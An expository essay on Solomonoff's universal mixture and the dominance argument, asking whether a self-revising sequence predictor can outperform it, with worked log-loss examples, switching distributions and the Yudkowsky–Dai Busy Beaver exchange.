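# Universal mixtures and self-revising learners: what the dominance argument shows

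## Sequence prediction, probability mixtures and self-revising learners

Sequence prediction is the problem of forecasting the next item in a series from the items that came before it. In the simplest case the items are bits, and before each new bit the forecaster states the probabilities of a 0 and a 1. Almost any data can be put in this form, since weather records, texts and films can all be coded as bits. In the early 1960s the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting every such series by averaging the forecasts of all possible prediction programs, giving more weight to those that have forecast well so far. Theorists now call a precise version of this average the universal mixture. Under a standard measure of loss, its total loss never exceeds that of any given program in the average by more than a fixed amount, however long the series runs and whatever the bits turn out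 to be.

That guarantee raises a problem for the study of self-revising learners. A program that rewrites its own prediction method halfway through a series is still a program, so the average already includes its forecasts. Rewriting therefore seems to improve on a formula that never changes by at most a fixed amount. Whether the improvement is that limited depends on the exact definitions of "program", "loss" and "revise".

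### Predictors and their losses

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) treats a predictor as a fixed function from each finite history of bits to probabilities for the next bit. For example, a predictor we can call the repeater gives each bit probability 1/2 at the start, and from then on gives 3/4 to whichever bit came last. Its forecasts change with the last bit, favouring 1 after a 1 and 0 after a 0, but the function from histories to forecasts stays the same.

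Multiplying a predictor's successive probabilities gives a probability for a whole string. For the string 110, the repeater's probabilities multiply to 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/32. Doing this for every string yields a measure, which is an assignment of probabilities to finite bit strings in which the empty string gets 1 and the probabilities of a string's two one-bit extensions sum to its own. For instance, the repeater gives 11 a probability of 3/8, which is the sum of the 9/32 it gives 111 and the 3/32 it gives 110. Division recovers the predictor's forecasts from the measure. Dividing the probability of 110 by that of 11 gives the forecast of 1/4 for the last bit. A predictor and a measure are therefore equivalent, except that the measure doesn't determine forecasts after strings of probability zero, because that would require dividing by zero.

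A semimeasure is like a measure, except that the probabilities of a string's two one-bit extensions may sum to less than the probability of the string itself. For example, if a program prints a single 1 and then runs forever without printing anything more, the string 1 gets probability 1, while 10 and 11 both get 0. The missing probability is the chance that no further bit arrives.

Log loss scores a forecast by taking minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the bit that occurred. The loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, zero for 1 and infinite for 0. Because logarithms turn products into sums, a predictor's total loss on a string is minus the logarithm of the probability its measure gives that string. On 110, the repeater's total loss is about 3.42 bits. A second predictor, the coin, assigns probability 1/2 to every bit, so its total loss is exactly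 3 bits. Regret is one predictor's total loss minus another's on the same observed sequence, so the repeater's regret relative to the coin is about 0.42 bits here.

### Mixing two predictors

Someone who cannot choose between the coin and the repeater can forecast with a weighted average of the two, starting with a weight of 1/2 on each. After each bit, they multiply each predictor's weight by the probability it gave to that bit, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. The following example uses the string 110.

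| Bit that occurred | Coin's probability for it | Repeater's probability for it | Mixture's probability for it | New weights (coin, repeater) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 5/8 | 2/5, 3/5 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 7/20 | 4/7, 3/7 |

The first bit leaves the weights unchanged, because both predictors gave it the same probability. The second 1 shifts weight to the repeater, and the 0 shifts it back, leaving the repeater with less weight than it started with. The product of the mixture's three probabilities is 7/64. Averaging the probabilities that the two measures give the whole sequence, half of 1/8 plus half of 3/32, produces the same number without updating any weights. The mixture is therefore itself a measure and a single fixed predictor, even though a step-by-step description of it sounds like a learner changing its mind about which predictor to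 trust.

The mixture's loss on 110 is about 3.19 bits, 0.19 more than the coin's. Its loss on any string is at most one bit more than the coin's or the repeater's, because its probability for the string is half the coin's probability plus half the repeater's, and halving a probability adds one bit of log loss. The same reasoning works for any pool, meaning the set of predictors or distributions over which a mixture is taken. Sterkenburg proves that if a member of the pool has starting weight w, the mixture's regret relative to that member is at most −log w on every sequence.

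### Every program at once

The universal mixture extends the pool to every computable measure. A measure is computable if a program that always halts can calculate its probabilities to any required accuracy. K(P) is the length in bits of the shortest program for P on a fixed general-purpose computer, called the reference machine. K is small for the repeater and large for a predictor with a thousand arbitrary numbers built into it.

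Each P gets a starting weight of 2^−K(P), where K(P) is the length in bits of the shortest program for P. The machine accepts only programs that mark their own end, so no program is the beginning of another. If fair coin tosses determine the bits, a particular 20-bit program comes up with probability 2^−20, about one in a million. Two different programs cannot both come up on the same run of tosses, so the probabilities of all programs sum to at most 1. The weights are therefore all positive and also sum to at most 1.

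One would like to mix over the computable measures and stop there. The trouble is that no program can list exactly those, since the list would have to leave out every program that gets stuck somewhere. The way round is to let in the ones that get stuck as well, which is where semimeasures come from. The enlarged pool consists of all lower semicomputable semimeasures. "Lower semicomputable" means that a program can approximate the values from below, without ever reporting how close it has come. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, define a universal mixture as a weighted sum over this pool:

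M(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + w₃P₃(x) + …

Every weight in the mixture is positive, and the weights sum to at most 1. An older construction gives exactly the same class of mixtures. In that construction, a universal machine reads an endless run of coin tosses as its program, and M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x.

Dominance now follows just as it did for two predictors. Strike out every term of the sum except the one for P, and what remains is

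M(x) ≥ w · P(x) for every string x,

where w, the weight of P, is about 2 to the power −K(P). In terms of losses, M's regret relative to P is at most about K(P) bits, on any string of any length.

*Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) illustrates the practical benefit with a sequence whose even-numbered bits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered bits are random. M's forecasts approach 1/2 for the odd-numbered bits, which is the best possible, and certainty of the correct digit for the even-numbered ones. M does not need to be given π or the alternating pattern in advance.

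Any positive weights would give a dominance inequality, though with a different constant, so the preference for short programs matters less here than its fame suggests. Sterkenburg argues that M's forecasts are provably reliable because of dominance, and that it is unclear what the appeal to simplicity adds.

### Solomonoff's part and Levin's

Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) offers four models for extrapolating a sequence. One amounts to Bayesian updating from prior probabilities that depend on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print the sequence. The paper contains few rigorous results, according to its abstract. Solomonoff also proposed combining all computable conditional probabilities into one forecast. Gács and Vitányi call this proposal tentative and overly complex, but say that a theorem of Leonid Levin's vindicated the idea.

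The theorem appears in a survey by Zvonkin and Levin (1970), *The complexity of finite objects*. There is a semi-computable measure (in present terms, a lower semicomputable semimeasure) that, multiplied by a suitable constant, is at least as large as any other on every string. Zvonkin and Levin add that the computable measures contain no such universal member, and give this as a reason for introducing the wider class. Levin wanted a framework for complexity and randomness, and according to Gács and Vitányi he did not devise the universal semimeasure in response to Solomonoff. Solomonoff welcomed it, but it bothered him that M is only a semimeasure, and he continued to argue for a rescaled version whose probabilities sum to one.

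Sterkenburg distinguishes two defences of M. The first is that M predicts well because the world produces its data by some computable process, and M will converge on that process. This assumption about the world is contestable. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Schervish, who remarked that nature, as far as he knew, is not subject to the computability restrictions that statisticians face. The second defence is that M does nearly as well as any computable predictor, whatever the data. An argument about self-revising learners needs only the second defence, which requires the learners to be computable but assumes nothing about the data.

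### What a learner can revise

A self-revising learner is a program that can change its prediction rules, its selection rule or its own code as it runs. The selection rule uses past results to choose which prediction rule to use next. For example, a program might store the coin and the repeater and forecast with whichever has lost less so far. After a thousand bits, it detects that the source's pattern keeps changing, so it revises its selection rule to compare losses over only the last hundred bits.

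"Revision" covers at least five different things, and arguments about self-improvement often slide from one to another.

1. Its forecasts. The mixture of coin and repeater raises its probability for a 1 from 1/2 to 5/8 after seeing a 1. A fixed predictor can do that, and nothing in its rule has changed.
2. Its selection rule. The program in the example above changes how it judges its prediction rules, and keeps the prediction rules themselves.
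3. Its list of hypotheses. A learner that knows only the coin and the repeater meets the string 01010101, on which the repeater does terribly and the coin no better than chance, and writes itself a new rule that expects alternation.
4. Its standard of success. The learner stops counting log loss and starts counting wrong guesses, or it concludes that some of the bits it used for scoring were faulty readings.
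5. Its own running code in the world. The learner overwrites the file from which a physical computer is executing it, and as a result may crash, run out of memory, or alter what its sensors record next.

Demski (2020), in *Learning Normativity*, gives a reason for a learner to consider revising its standard of success, even though that standard is normally used to judge revisions. Writing about AI systems that learn from people, Demski holds that no kind of feedback deserves complete trust. Humans will mislabel a few examples of good and bad behaviour, and some of their examples of sound inference will also be wrong. Demski concludes that nobody can define the loss function perfectly at any level, and that a learner that treats its current score as final will learn the mistakes along with everything else.

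Ordinary changes of forecast can look from outside much like the deeper kinds of revision, because much of what looks like choosing a new method can take place inside one fixed function. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict sequences from many different sources. They cite an earlier result that a fully trained network of this kind behaves like a single Bayesian mixture over all the tasks it trained on. Given a new sequence, the network seems to identify the kind of source and adopt a suitable method. In one test, the number of earlier symbols that mattered for the next one varied from place to place, and the larger networks predicted as well as the optimal mixture for that data.

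### The argument

The dominance argument starts from the fact that a self-revising learner, whatever it rewrites along the way, turns each history of bits into probabilities for the next bit. If a program that always halts can calculate those probabilities, the learner defines a computable measure P. The universal mixture contains P with a weight of about 2 to the power −K(P). Therefore, on every sequence, the mixture's total log loss exceeds the learner's by at most about K(P) bits.

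If this holds without limit, a theory of self-revising learners adds nothing to a theory of one fixed predictor. Suppose someone proves that a scheme for rewriting selection rules keeps losses low on some difficult class of sequences. The universal mixture M then also keeps losses low on that class, up to a constant, without any such scheme. How a learner should revise itself would remain a question for engineers, who have to build something that runs. They cannot run M itself, because its forecasts are only limit-computable, which means that a program can approximate them by guesses that converge but may move up or down on the way.

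*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* criticizes Solomonoff's theory for dealing only with sequential prediction in realizable settings, where the true source is among the hypotheses. The objection about realizability does not apply to the dominance argument, which compares M with a learner on every sequence and assumes nothing about where the sequence came from. The objection about sequential prediction does apply. A learner fits all four sentences if it only forecasts the next bit of a sequence it cannot influence and keeps log loss as its score, but a learner that changes its score, or whose rewritten code changes which bits arrive, does not obviously fit the last one.

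## How a learner that rewrites itself reduces to one fixed probability distribution

The dominance argument starts by treating a self-revising learner as one fixed predictor, even though the learner replaces its own code. Most of the proof consists of identifying what stays the same when the code changes.

### From a program to a function

A running program's state is everything in its memory at a given moment. For a self-revising learner, the state includes its record of past bits, its prediction rules, its selection rule and the code it is currently running. The processor that runs this code follows the same instruction set however often the code changes.

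The processor runs from the starting state until the learner outputs its forecast for the first bit. The first bit then arrives, and the processor runs on until the second forecast. Nothing else enters the machine, so the starting program and the first bit together fix the state behind the second forecast, including any code the learner has written for itself by then. Later steps work the same way. If the starting program and the first t bits fix the state after t bits, then that state and bit t + 1 fix the next one. By induction, the starting program and the history fix every state, and therefore every forecast. (A learner that also takes in proposals from outside does not fit this proof, because its history of bits leaves the proposals out.)

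Two copies of the learner that both receive 0110 end up with identical code, while a third copy that receives 0111 may end up with quite different code. The function from histories to forecasts covers both of these histories, as well as all the histories that never occur.

The 2008 blog post *Complexity and Intelligence* contains an informal version of this idea. According to the post, a closed system with unlimited memory could write out every sensory experience it might have within some number of steps, along with its reaction to each, including decisions to learn in a new way. The post argues that a mind that sees X and then decides to learn differently must already have believed that seeing X was a reason to do so.

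The post mainly argues that a system can become more capable without increasing its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. It accepts that a closed system cannot raise this complexity, but denies that this prevents the system from improving itself. If a program simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms and prints the winner, the winner is no more complex in this sense than the program. The same reasoning applies to a learner that breeds its own prediction rules. Describing its whole function from histories to forecasts requires only the starting program and a fixed set of instructions for running it, although describing the code it holds at some moment may also require the history.

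Multiplying the learner's forecasts along each string then gives a measure P, as it did for the repeater. If the learner always produces a forecast, P is also computable, because a program can run the learner from its starting state, feed it the bits of any string and multiply its forecasts for those bits.

### A rewrite, bit by bit

Suppose a learner has two prediction rules. Rule R gives probability 3/4 to a repeat of the last bit, and rule S gives 3/4 to a change. Both rules give each value of the first bit probability 1/2. A rule succeeds when the bit it favoured occurs, and the learner uses the rule with more past successes, or R if they are tied. It also has an instruction to replace this selection rule, after two misses in a row, with one that uses whichever prediction rule was right on the last bit. The string to be predicted is 00010101.

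| Bit that occurred | Rule in use | Probability for the bit | Successes so far (R, S) | Probability without the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | neither | 1/2 | 0, 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | R | 3/4 | 1, 0 | 3/4 |
| 0 | R | 3/4 | 2, 0 | 3/4 |
| 1 | R | 1/4 | 2, 1 | 1/4 |
| 0 | R | 1/4 | 2, 2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | S | 3/4 | 2, 3 | 1/4 |
| 0 | S | 3/4 | 2, 4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | S | 3/4 | 2, 5 | 3/4 |

The learner rewrites its selection rule after the fifth bit. The old rule would have resulted in a tie and a return to R, which predicts the sixth bit incorrectly. The new rule selects S, which predicts both the fifth and sixth bits correctly. The learner's probabilities multiply to 243/32768, a total loss of 7.08 bits. Without the rewrite, they would multiply to 81/32768, a loss of 8.66 bits. Assigning probability 1/2 to every bit would lose exactly 8 bits, so the learner does better than that only because of the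 rewrite.

The learner's forecasts can also be described without mentioning rewriting, as one fixed function of the history. The function replays the history to find the first point, if any, at which the rule with more successes has missed twice in a row. If there is no such point, it favours the rule with more successes. If there is one, it predicts another repeat if the last bit was a repeat, and another change if it was a change. On 00000000 the replay finds no misses, and P gives that string probability 2187/32768.

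### Programs that hang, and programs that toss coins

Suppose a bug in the replacement code makes the learner run forever after 00010 without producing another forecast. P then gives 00010 a probability of 9/512 and every longer string that begins with it a probability of 0, so P is only a semimeasure. It is still lower semicomputable, and so still in the pool for the universal mixture M. The program that approximates P from below outputs 0 for a string until the learner has produced all the forecasts for it, and then outputs their product. While the program is waiting for a forecast, it cannot determine whether the learner is stuck or just slow.

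A learner can leave a similar gap without hanging. If it gives a bit probability 0 and the bit occurs, the product is 0 from then on, whatever the learner does later. Sterkenburg, borrowing a phrase, says the corresponding predictor would "go into a coma", and adds that it drops out of the mixture. The learner may still be running, and may have rewritten its rules so that they never give probability 0 again and forecast very well ever since. Its total log loss is still infinite, and P does not reflect the improvement.

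Some learners use random numbers, so two copies with the same program and history can give different forecasts. We can get a single forecast by averaging over the random numbers. Suppose our learner tosses a fair coin after its second miss and rewrites its selection rule only on heads. Its average probability for 00010101 is half of 243/32768 plus half of 81/32768, which is 81/16384. Each toss outcome defines a measure, so the average over outcomes is also a measure. As in the mixture of the coin and the repeater, outcomes that have led to good forecasts get more weight in the average's later forecasts.

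The averaged measure loses 7.66 bits on the string. The learner loses 7.08 on heads and 8.66 on tails, an average of 7.87. Because the logarithm is concave, the averaged measure never loses more than the learner does on average over its tosses. But it can lose more than the learner does on a lucky run, such as heads here, so a guarantee based on the averaged measure applies to the learner's average loss.

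Sterkenburg treats randomness more generally, with machines that read endless coin tosses, as in the older construction of M. Such a machine defines a computable measure if its output continues forever with probability 1, and every computable measure comes from some such machine. If the machines may also stop producing output, they define exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures, so randomness adds no distributions that aren't already in the pool.

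### The same correspondence in statistics

Statisticians use this correspondence in the prequential approach, which goes back to Philip Dawid's *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). The approach judges a statistical method by turning it into a forecasting system and scoring its one-step-ahead forecasts. Dawid explains in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis* that the word "prequential" combines "probabilistic" or "predictive" with "sequential".

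Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability* (1999), state the same equivalence between forecasting rules and distributions over whole sequences, but they do not require every forecaster to have a rule. A weather forecaster may give a chance of rain each morning without following a fixed strategy. Those forecasts alone are not enough for the reduction, because a distribution over whole sequences also requires the forecasts that would have followed other weather. If the learner is a program, it already determines those forecasts.

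Dawid and Vovk also propose a weak prequential principle, under which a test of a forecaster may depend only on the forecasts it issued and the outcomes that occurred. Log loss satisfies this principle, but some tests do not. For example, a second predictor might start with 1/2, like the repeater, but give probability 3/4 to the second bit being 1, whatever the first bit was. On the string 11, the two issue identical forecasts. Before any bits arrive, though, the repeater's overall probability that the second bit will be 1 is 1/2, while the other predictor's is 3/4. A test that compared the second bit with those overall probabilities would treat the two predictors differently despite their identical forecasts, so it violates the principle.

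The log loss of a self-revising learner therefore doesn't depend on how it arrived at its forecasts. Rule S, used throughout, also gives 00010101 a probability of 243/32768. It gets the two early repeats wrong and every later bit right, so its total loss is the same as that of the learner that rewrote itself. Their total losses differ only on other strings, such as 00000000, where rule S loses 15 bits and the learner loses 3.91.

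Dawid and Vovk describe a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against a forecaster at odds the forecaster considers fair. If the gambler bets according to a measure Q and the forecaster uses P, the gambler has Q(x)/P(x) pounds after a string x. If this amount grows without limit, the forecaster is discredited. If the rewriting learner bets this way against the version of itself that never rewrites, it turns £1 into £3 on the string 00010101.

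### Forecasts beyond the next bit

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* describes a coherent Bayesian as someone who has a joint probability distribution over everything observable and forecasts by working out what it implies given the data so far. The reduction instead starts with a learner's next-bit forecasts and builds the joint distribution that would lead a coherent Bayesian to issue them. The learner's other opinions need not agree with that distribution.

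Suppose a learner outputs 0.9 as the probability that the bit after next will be a 1. Its code also schedules a revision, and the revised rule will give a probability of 0.3 for that bit, whichever bit comes first. Let q be the learner's probability that the next bit is a 1. The derived measure then gives the bit after next a probability of

q × 0.3 + (1 − q) × 0.3 = 0.3

of being a 1. The 0.9 appears nowhere in it.

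That is a loss if 0.9 was the better forecast. One can recover part of it by writing another program that runs the learner, stores each of its two-step forecasts, and issues it one bit later as a next-bit forecast. This program also defines a computable measure, so the universal mixture M contains it too. However, M then makes its competing next-bit forecast one bit later than the learner made the original, with an extra bit of evidence. The dominance guarantee covers those next-bit forecasts, but it does not show that M's two-step forecasts would do as well as the learner's.

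The 0.9 and the 0.3 might still be consistent if the learner has learned something in between. In the standard Bayesian account, someone who learns that E is true conditions on E, replacing P(A) with P(A given E), which is the probability of A and E together divided by the probability of E. But people and programs often change their probabilities without being able to state any E. In a dim room, for instance, a person may become more confident that a chair is green even though no proposition captures what they saw.

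Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, asks when such a shift could be conditioning on some proposition, even one the agent cannot express. Huttegger starts from a theorem by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell about a single shift from one distribution to another. With finitely many possibilities, the shift can be conditioning in some larger space if and only if every possibility with positive probability afterwards had positive probability before. A drop from 0.9 to 0.3 meets this condition. For example, it can be represented as conditioning on an event of probability 1/7 that lowers the forecast to 0.3, while the event's failure to occur would raise the forecast to 1. The weighted average of the two forecasts is 1/7 × 0.3 + 6/7 × 1 = 0.9.

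This representation requires some chance that the forecast will rise, but our learner's forecast falls to 0.3 in every case. Huttegger extends the theorem to a set of possible later distributions. All the possible shifts can be represented as conditioning on one set of pieces of evidence, exactly one of which is true, if and only if the earlier distribution is an average of the later ones, weighted by the probability of each piece of evidence. Any average of 0.3 and 0.3 is 0.3, which is below the learner's earlier forecast, so no evidence, known or unknown to the learner, could account for its shift.

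When the weighted average of the possible later distributions equals the earlier distribution, the larger space is easy to build. Each later distribution gets a label, which need not mean anything to the agent. Each pair of outcome and label gets a probability equal to the label's weight times the outcome's probability in the corresponding distribution. Conditioning on a label then gives that later distribution, and summing over the labels gives the earlier one.

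The example passes Huttegger's condition if the revised rule instead gives 0.95 after a 1 and 0.7 after a 0. Then 0.9 = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7, so the shift can be conditioning. But the derived measure agrees with the 0.9 only if the learner's probability that the next bit is a 1 is also 0.8. If that probability is 0.5, the derived measure gives 0.825. Huttegger's condition doesn't require the weights to match the learner's probabilities for the next bit when it is applied only to the bit after next. It does require this when applied to both bits jointly, because the learner will be certain of the next bit once it has arrived, so the weight on its distribution after a 1 must equal its earlier probability of a 1.

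A learner that fails the condition can accept trades that guarantee a loss. When it gives a probability of 0.9 that the bit after next will be 1, it will pay 85p for a ticket worth £1 if that bit is 1. One bit later, its forecast has dropped to 0.3, and it will sell the ticket for 35p. It loses 50p whatever the bits turn out to be. The measure built from its next-bit forecasts doesn't have this problem, because the reduction uses only those forecasts and leaves out the 0.9 forecast that conflicted with them.

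Huttegger applies the result to a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms that is similar to a self-revising program. In the model, an automaton's probabilities shift in ways that don't look like conditioning to its engineer. Skyrms suggests that the automaton may be conditioning on propositions in its machine language that the engineer cannot see. By Huttegger's theorem, this is possible only if the earlier probabilities are a weighted average of the possible later ones.

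Huttegger treats the condition as necessary for rational learning but warns that it is not sufficient. He discusses an agent with two possible later states of belief. In each, the agent gives probability 9/10 to being in the other state and 1/10 to being in the one it is in. A suitable average of the two lets us represent the shift as conditioning, but both states are plainly defective.

### The human mathematician

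The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the cryptographer Wei Dai argued over the reduction online in 2008 and 2009, with a human mathematician in place of the self-revising program. Dai's example used the Busy Beaver numbers, where BB(n) is the most steps that any n-state Turing machine, a simple idealized computer, can take before halting. The numbers grow so fast that no program can calculate BB(n) for every n. Dai's sequence is BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, and so on.

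Dai asked for the probability that another 0 would ever appear. He argued that during a long enough run of 1s, that probability would fall towards zero under Solomonoff's method, while a mathematician who suspected what the sequence was would keep it above some fixed level. If no 0 appeared when expected, the mathematician would keep the hypothesis and conclude that the next Busy Beaver number was bigger than expected. So a human, though presumably no more powerful than a computer, seemed to predict better than the universal mixture.

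Yudkowsky answered with this reduction, in nearly the same words. He proposed repeatedly asking the mathematician for the probability that the next bit is 0. If the mathematician is computable, the answers form a computable distribution, which the mixture already contains, whether or not the mathematician reasons like a Bayesian.

The two were partly answering different questions, because "will there ever be another 0?" concerns all later bits, not just the next one. Suppose that during a run of 1s the mathematician's probabilities for a 0 on the next bit are 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on. The chance that every later bit is a 1 is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which approaches 1/2. The measure derived from these forecasts therefore gives an even chance that no 0 ever comes, even if the mathematician feels certain that one will. After one more 1, its probability of another 0 falls to 1/3, then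 to 1/4, and so on towards zero, which is the behaviour Dai objected to in Solomonoff's method.

The mathematician could avoid this with next-bit probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, because then the chance of an endless run of 1s shrinks to zero. The mixture also contains that distribution, but dominance only limits how much worse M's next-bit forecasts can be, so M's probability of an eventual 0 can still fall as Dai described. Yudkowsky suggested putting the question about an eventual 0 to both parties separately, coded as an input. This would work for "will there be a 0 within the next million bits?", because the forecast can be scored once those bits arrive. But if no 0 ever comes, nobody can ever score a forecast about whether one will.

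In 2009 Yudkowsky restated the argument for anyone whose reasoning is computable, even if they reason about uncomputable things: "your ratiocinations appear somewhere in Solomonoff induction". Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, agreed that a computable human could not beat Solomonoff's distribution in a prediction game, even if the human came to believe in uncomputable physics. He still considered the general problem open, and *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* still lists the apparent impossibility of formalizing "actual" induction.

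Later in the thread, Dai objected that a person can believe the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and reason with that belief, without being able to calculate the number. Demski suggested calling such distributions incompletely specified, since the reasoner can prove only some facts about them. The same problem can arise with a program. Suppose a program prints "1/BB(n)" as its probability for a 0 after n bits. It always halts, and its printed forecasts form a fixed function of the history. But no program can turn all of them into decimals, because such a program could be used to bound every Busy Beaver number. The forecasts still define a measure, but it is not computable, and the universal mixture does not contain it.

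## The bound on the mixture's extra loss, and how long it takes to matter

Because the universal mixture M contains the measure P that describes a self-revising learner, dominance limits M's regret relative to the learner to about K(P) bits. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, state P's weight in M up to a constant factor that does not depend on P. If that factor adds c bits, then for every string x:

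M's total log loss on x ≤ P's total log loss on x + K(P) + c

The constant c is the same for every learner. Since the starting program determines P, code that the learner writes later adds nothing to K(P). If a learner starts as a 5,000-bit program and then fills a disk with rules it writes itself, M's loss will still exceed the learner's by at most about 5,000 bits.

No forecaster could have a much smaller bound that holds for every learner. There are 2^10,000 strings of 10,000 bits, and M's probabilities for them sum to at most 1, so at least one string gets a probability of 2^−10,000 or less. M loses at least 10,000 bits on that string, while a predictor with the string built in loses nothing, and its program is only slightly longer than the string. M loses at least 9,990 bits on more than 99.9% of the 10,000-bit strings.

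### From bits of penalty to symbols of data

Rule S, which gives probability 3/4 to a change of bit, loses 0.415 bits on each bit of an alternating sequence, 0.585 less than coin-guessing. Suppose the learner that chooses between S and its opposite, R, had a 20-bit program (a real one would be longer). Once it had settled on S, its advantage over coin-guessing would match the 20-bit penalty after about 35 alternating bits. After a thousand such bits, the advantage would be 585 bits, and the penalty would still be 20.

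The bound takes longer to matter when the learner's program is long and its advantage is small. Suppose the program is 10,000 bits long and the learner's revisions gain 0.01 bit per symbol over some simple predictor. The learner is 10 bits ahead after 1,000 symbols and 1,000 bits ahead after 100,000. Until about a million symbols have passed, M's guarantee relative to the simple predictor is stronger than its guarantee relative to the learner, so the second guarantee adds nothing. The learner can stay ahead of M that whole time without violating the inequality.

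The bound limits how large M's extra loss can be, but not when it occurs. For example, a learner's program might store 10,000 patternless bits and first use them at its billionth forecast. M could match the learner until then and, if the sequence follows the stored bits, lose about 10,000 bits more than the learner over the next 10,000 forecasts. A long record of equal performance is therefore no evidence that the extra loss has already occurred.

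### Why switching beats a small mixture

A learner that revises its choice of rule can beat a small pool by far more than a few bits. One example is a sequence in which the first bit repeats 500 times and the bits then alternate 500 times. The table leaves out the first bit, on which every predictor listed loses one bit.

| Predictor | Loss on the repeats | Loss on the alternations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
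| R throughout | 207.5 | 1,000 | 1,207.5 |
| S throughout | 1,000 | 207.5 | 1,207.5 |
| Equal mixture of R and S | 208.5 | 999 | 1,207.5 |
| Coin | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| R, then S from the first alternation | 207.5 | 207.5 | 415 |
| Learner that rewrites its selection rule after two misses | 207.5 | 210.7 | 418.2 |

The mixture does worse than a coin flip. By the end of the repeats, the weight on S is 3^−500 times the weight on R. Each alternation triples the relative weight on S, so the two weights become equal only at the last bit. Until shortly before then, the mixture forecasts almost exactly as R does, and R is wrong on every alternation.

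*Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) gives the general version. If the best single member of a pool has starting weight w, the plain mixture's regret relative to it lies between 0 and −log w on any data. The upper limit is the familiar guarantee. The lower limit means the mixture never does better than its best member, so it also does badly overall when every member is bad for half the sequence.

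The same thing happens with real text. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) compares two models of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, one that predicts each character from the previous character and one that uses the previous two. The two-character model has more parameters to estimate, so it predicts worse at first. After about 100,000 characters, its total loss was roughly 40,000 bits higher than the simpler model's. It predicted better from then on, but its total loss remained higher until about 310,000 characters. In between, the plain mixture kept forecasting like the simpler model, which added some 40,000 bits to its loss. Van Erven and colleagues call this the catch-up phenomenon.

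Their remedy is to mix over switching schedules. For the R and S example, one can list 2,000 schedules. Each starts with R or S and changes to the other rule after some bit from the 1st to the 1,000th, where a change after the 1,000th means no change within the data. Each schedule is a predictor with weight 1/2,000. The best schedule loses 415 bits, and −log(1/2,000) is about 11, so the mixture loses at most 426. It actually loses about 425, because schedules that switch a bit or two early or late also contribute. Of the 11 bits, one is for not knowing in advance which rule comes first, and ten are for not knowing when to change.

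The general construction, the switch distribution, allows any number of switches among an infinite list of predictors. A schedule is a list of times with a predictor for each, and a prior distribution assigns each schedule a probability. Summing the schedules' probabilities for a string, weighted by that prior, gives a single measure. The switch distribution is therefore an ordinary Bayesian mixture over schedules rather than single predictors, and it is fixed from the start even though its forecasts follow one model and then another. Van Erven and colleagues prove that if the prior gives probability 1/2 to never switching, the switch distribution's loss exceeds the plain mixture's by at most one bit on any data. On *Dorian Gray*, it switches to the two-character model almost as soon as that model starts predicting better.

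Van Erven and colleagues also claimed that their method resolves an old conflict in statistics between criteria that pick the model that predicts best and criteria that reliably find the smallest correct model. A later survey, *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), concludes that the conflict is only almost solved, because the switch distribution finds the correct model but its predictions are optimal only to within a factor of about log log n, where n is the number of observations.

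Fixed Share, an algorithm by Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth, is a more efficient way to switch. After each bit it updates the weights as usual, then takes a fixed fraction α of the total weight and spreads it evenly over all the rules. No rule's weight can then shrink to 3^−500 of another's, so a rule that starts doing well recovers within a few bits. Fixed Share is also a Bayesian mixture over sequences of rules, in which a rule is chosen at random again with probability α before each bit. Koolen and de Rooij give a bound on its regret relative to any such sequence. For the one switch in our example, the bound is about 13.4 bits when α is 1/999 and about 157 bits when α is 1/10. The second bound is larger because the algorithm keeps giving weight to switches that don't happen. Koolen and de Rooij also describe variants that lower the switching rate over time or learn it from the data.

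All these switchers are computable, so M contains them. On the thousand bits above, M loses at most 426 bits plus the length of a program for the mixture of schedules. Revision improves greatly on a plain mixture of R and S because neither R nor S switches, but it cannot improve on M in the same way because M already contains the predictors that switch.

The rewriting learner in the table's last row does better than the mixture of schedules, losing only 418 bits, because its trigger of two misses happens to suit this sequence. If the later bits had run 00110011, alternating repeats and changes, its new rule would have been wrong every time and lost two bits for each bit of the sequence, while R and S would each have lost about 1.2. The mixture of schedules includes R throughout and S throughout, so it can never lose more than 11 bits more than either of them.

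The bound also requires comparing M with a rule for switching, not with the best switches in hindsight. A learner that uses its history to compute when to switch is a single program, so one constant covers all its switches. No such program gives the best schedule for data that nobody has seen yet. Specifying the time of one switch in a million bits of data takes about 20 bits, and each further switch adds to the total. M's regret relative to the best schedule in hindsight can therefore grow without limit, although its regret relative to any one learner is bounded.

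### Which machine measures the program

K(P) depends on the reference machine, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. But any universal machine can run programs written for a second machine if it first reads an interpreter, a program that imitates the second machine. If the interpreter takes 20,000 bits, switching from the second machine to the first adds at most about 20,000 bits to K(P), whatever P is. For the same reason, the total losses of the two machines' universal mixtures differ by at most a constant on every sequence.

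A bounded regret therefore stays bounded when the machine changes, but the bound can take much longer to become useful. If the 20-bit learner also needed the interpreter, its advantage over coin-guessing would take about 34,000 alternating bits to match the penalty, instead of 35.

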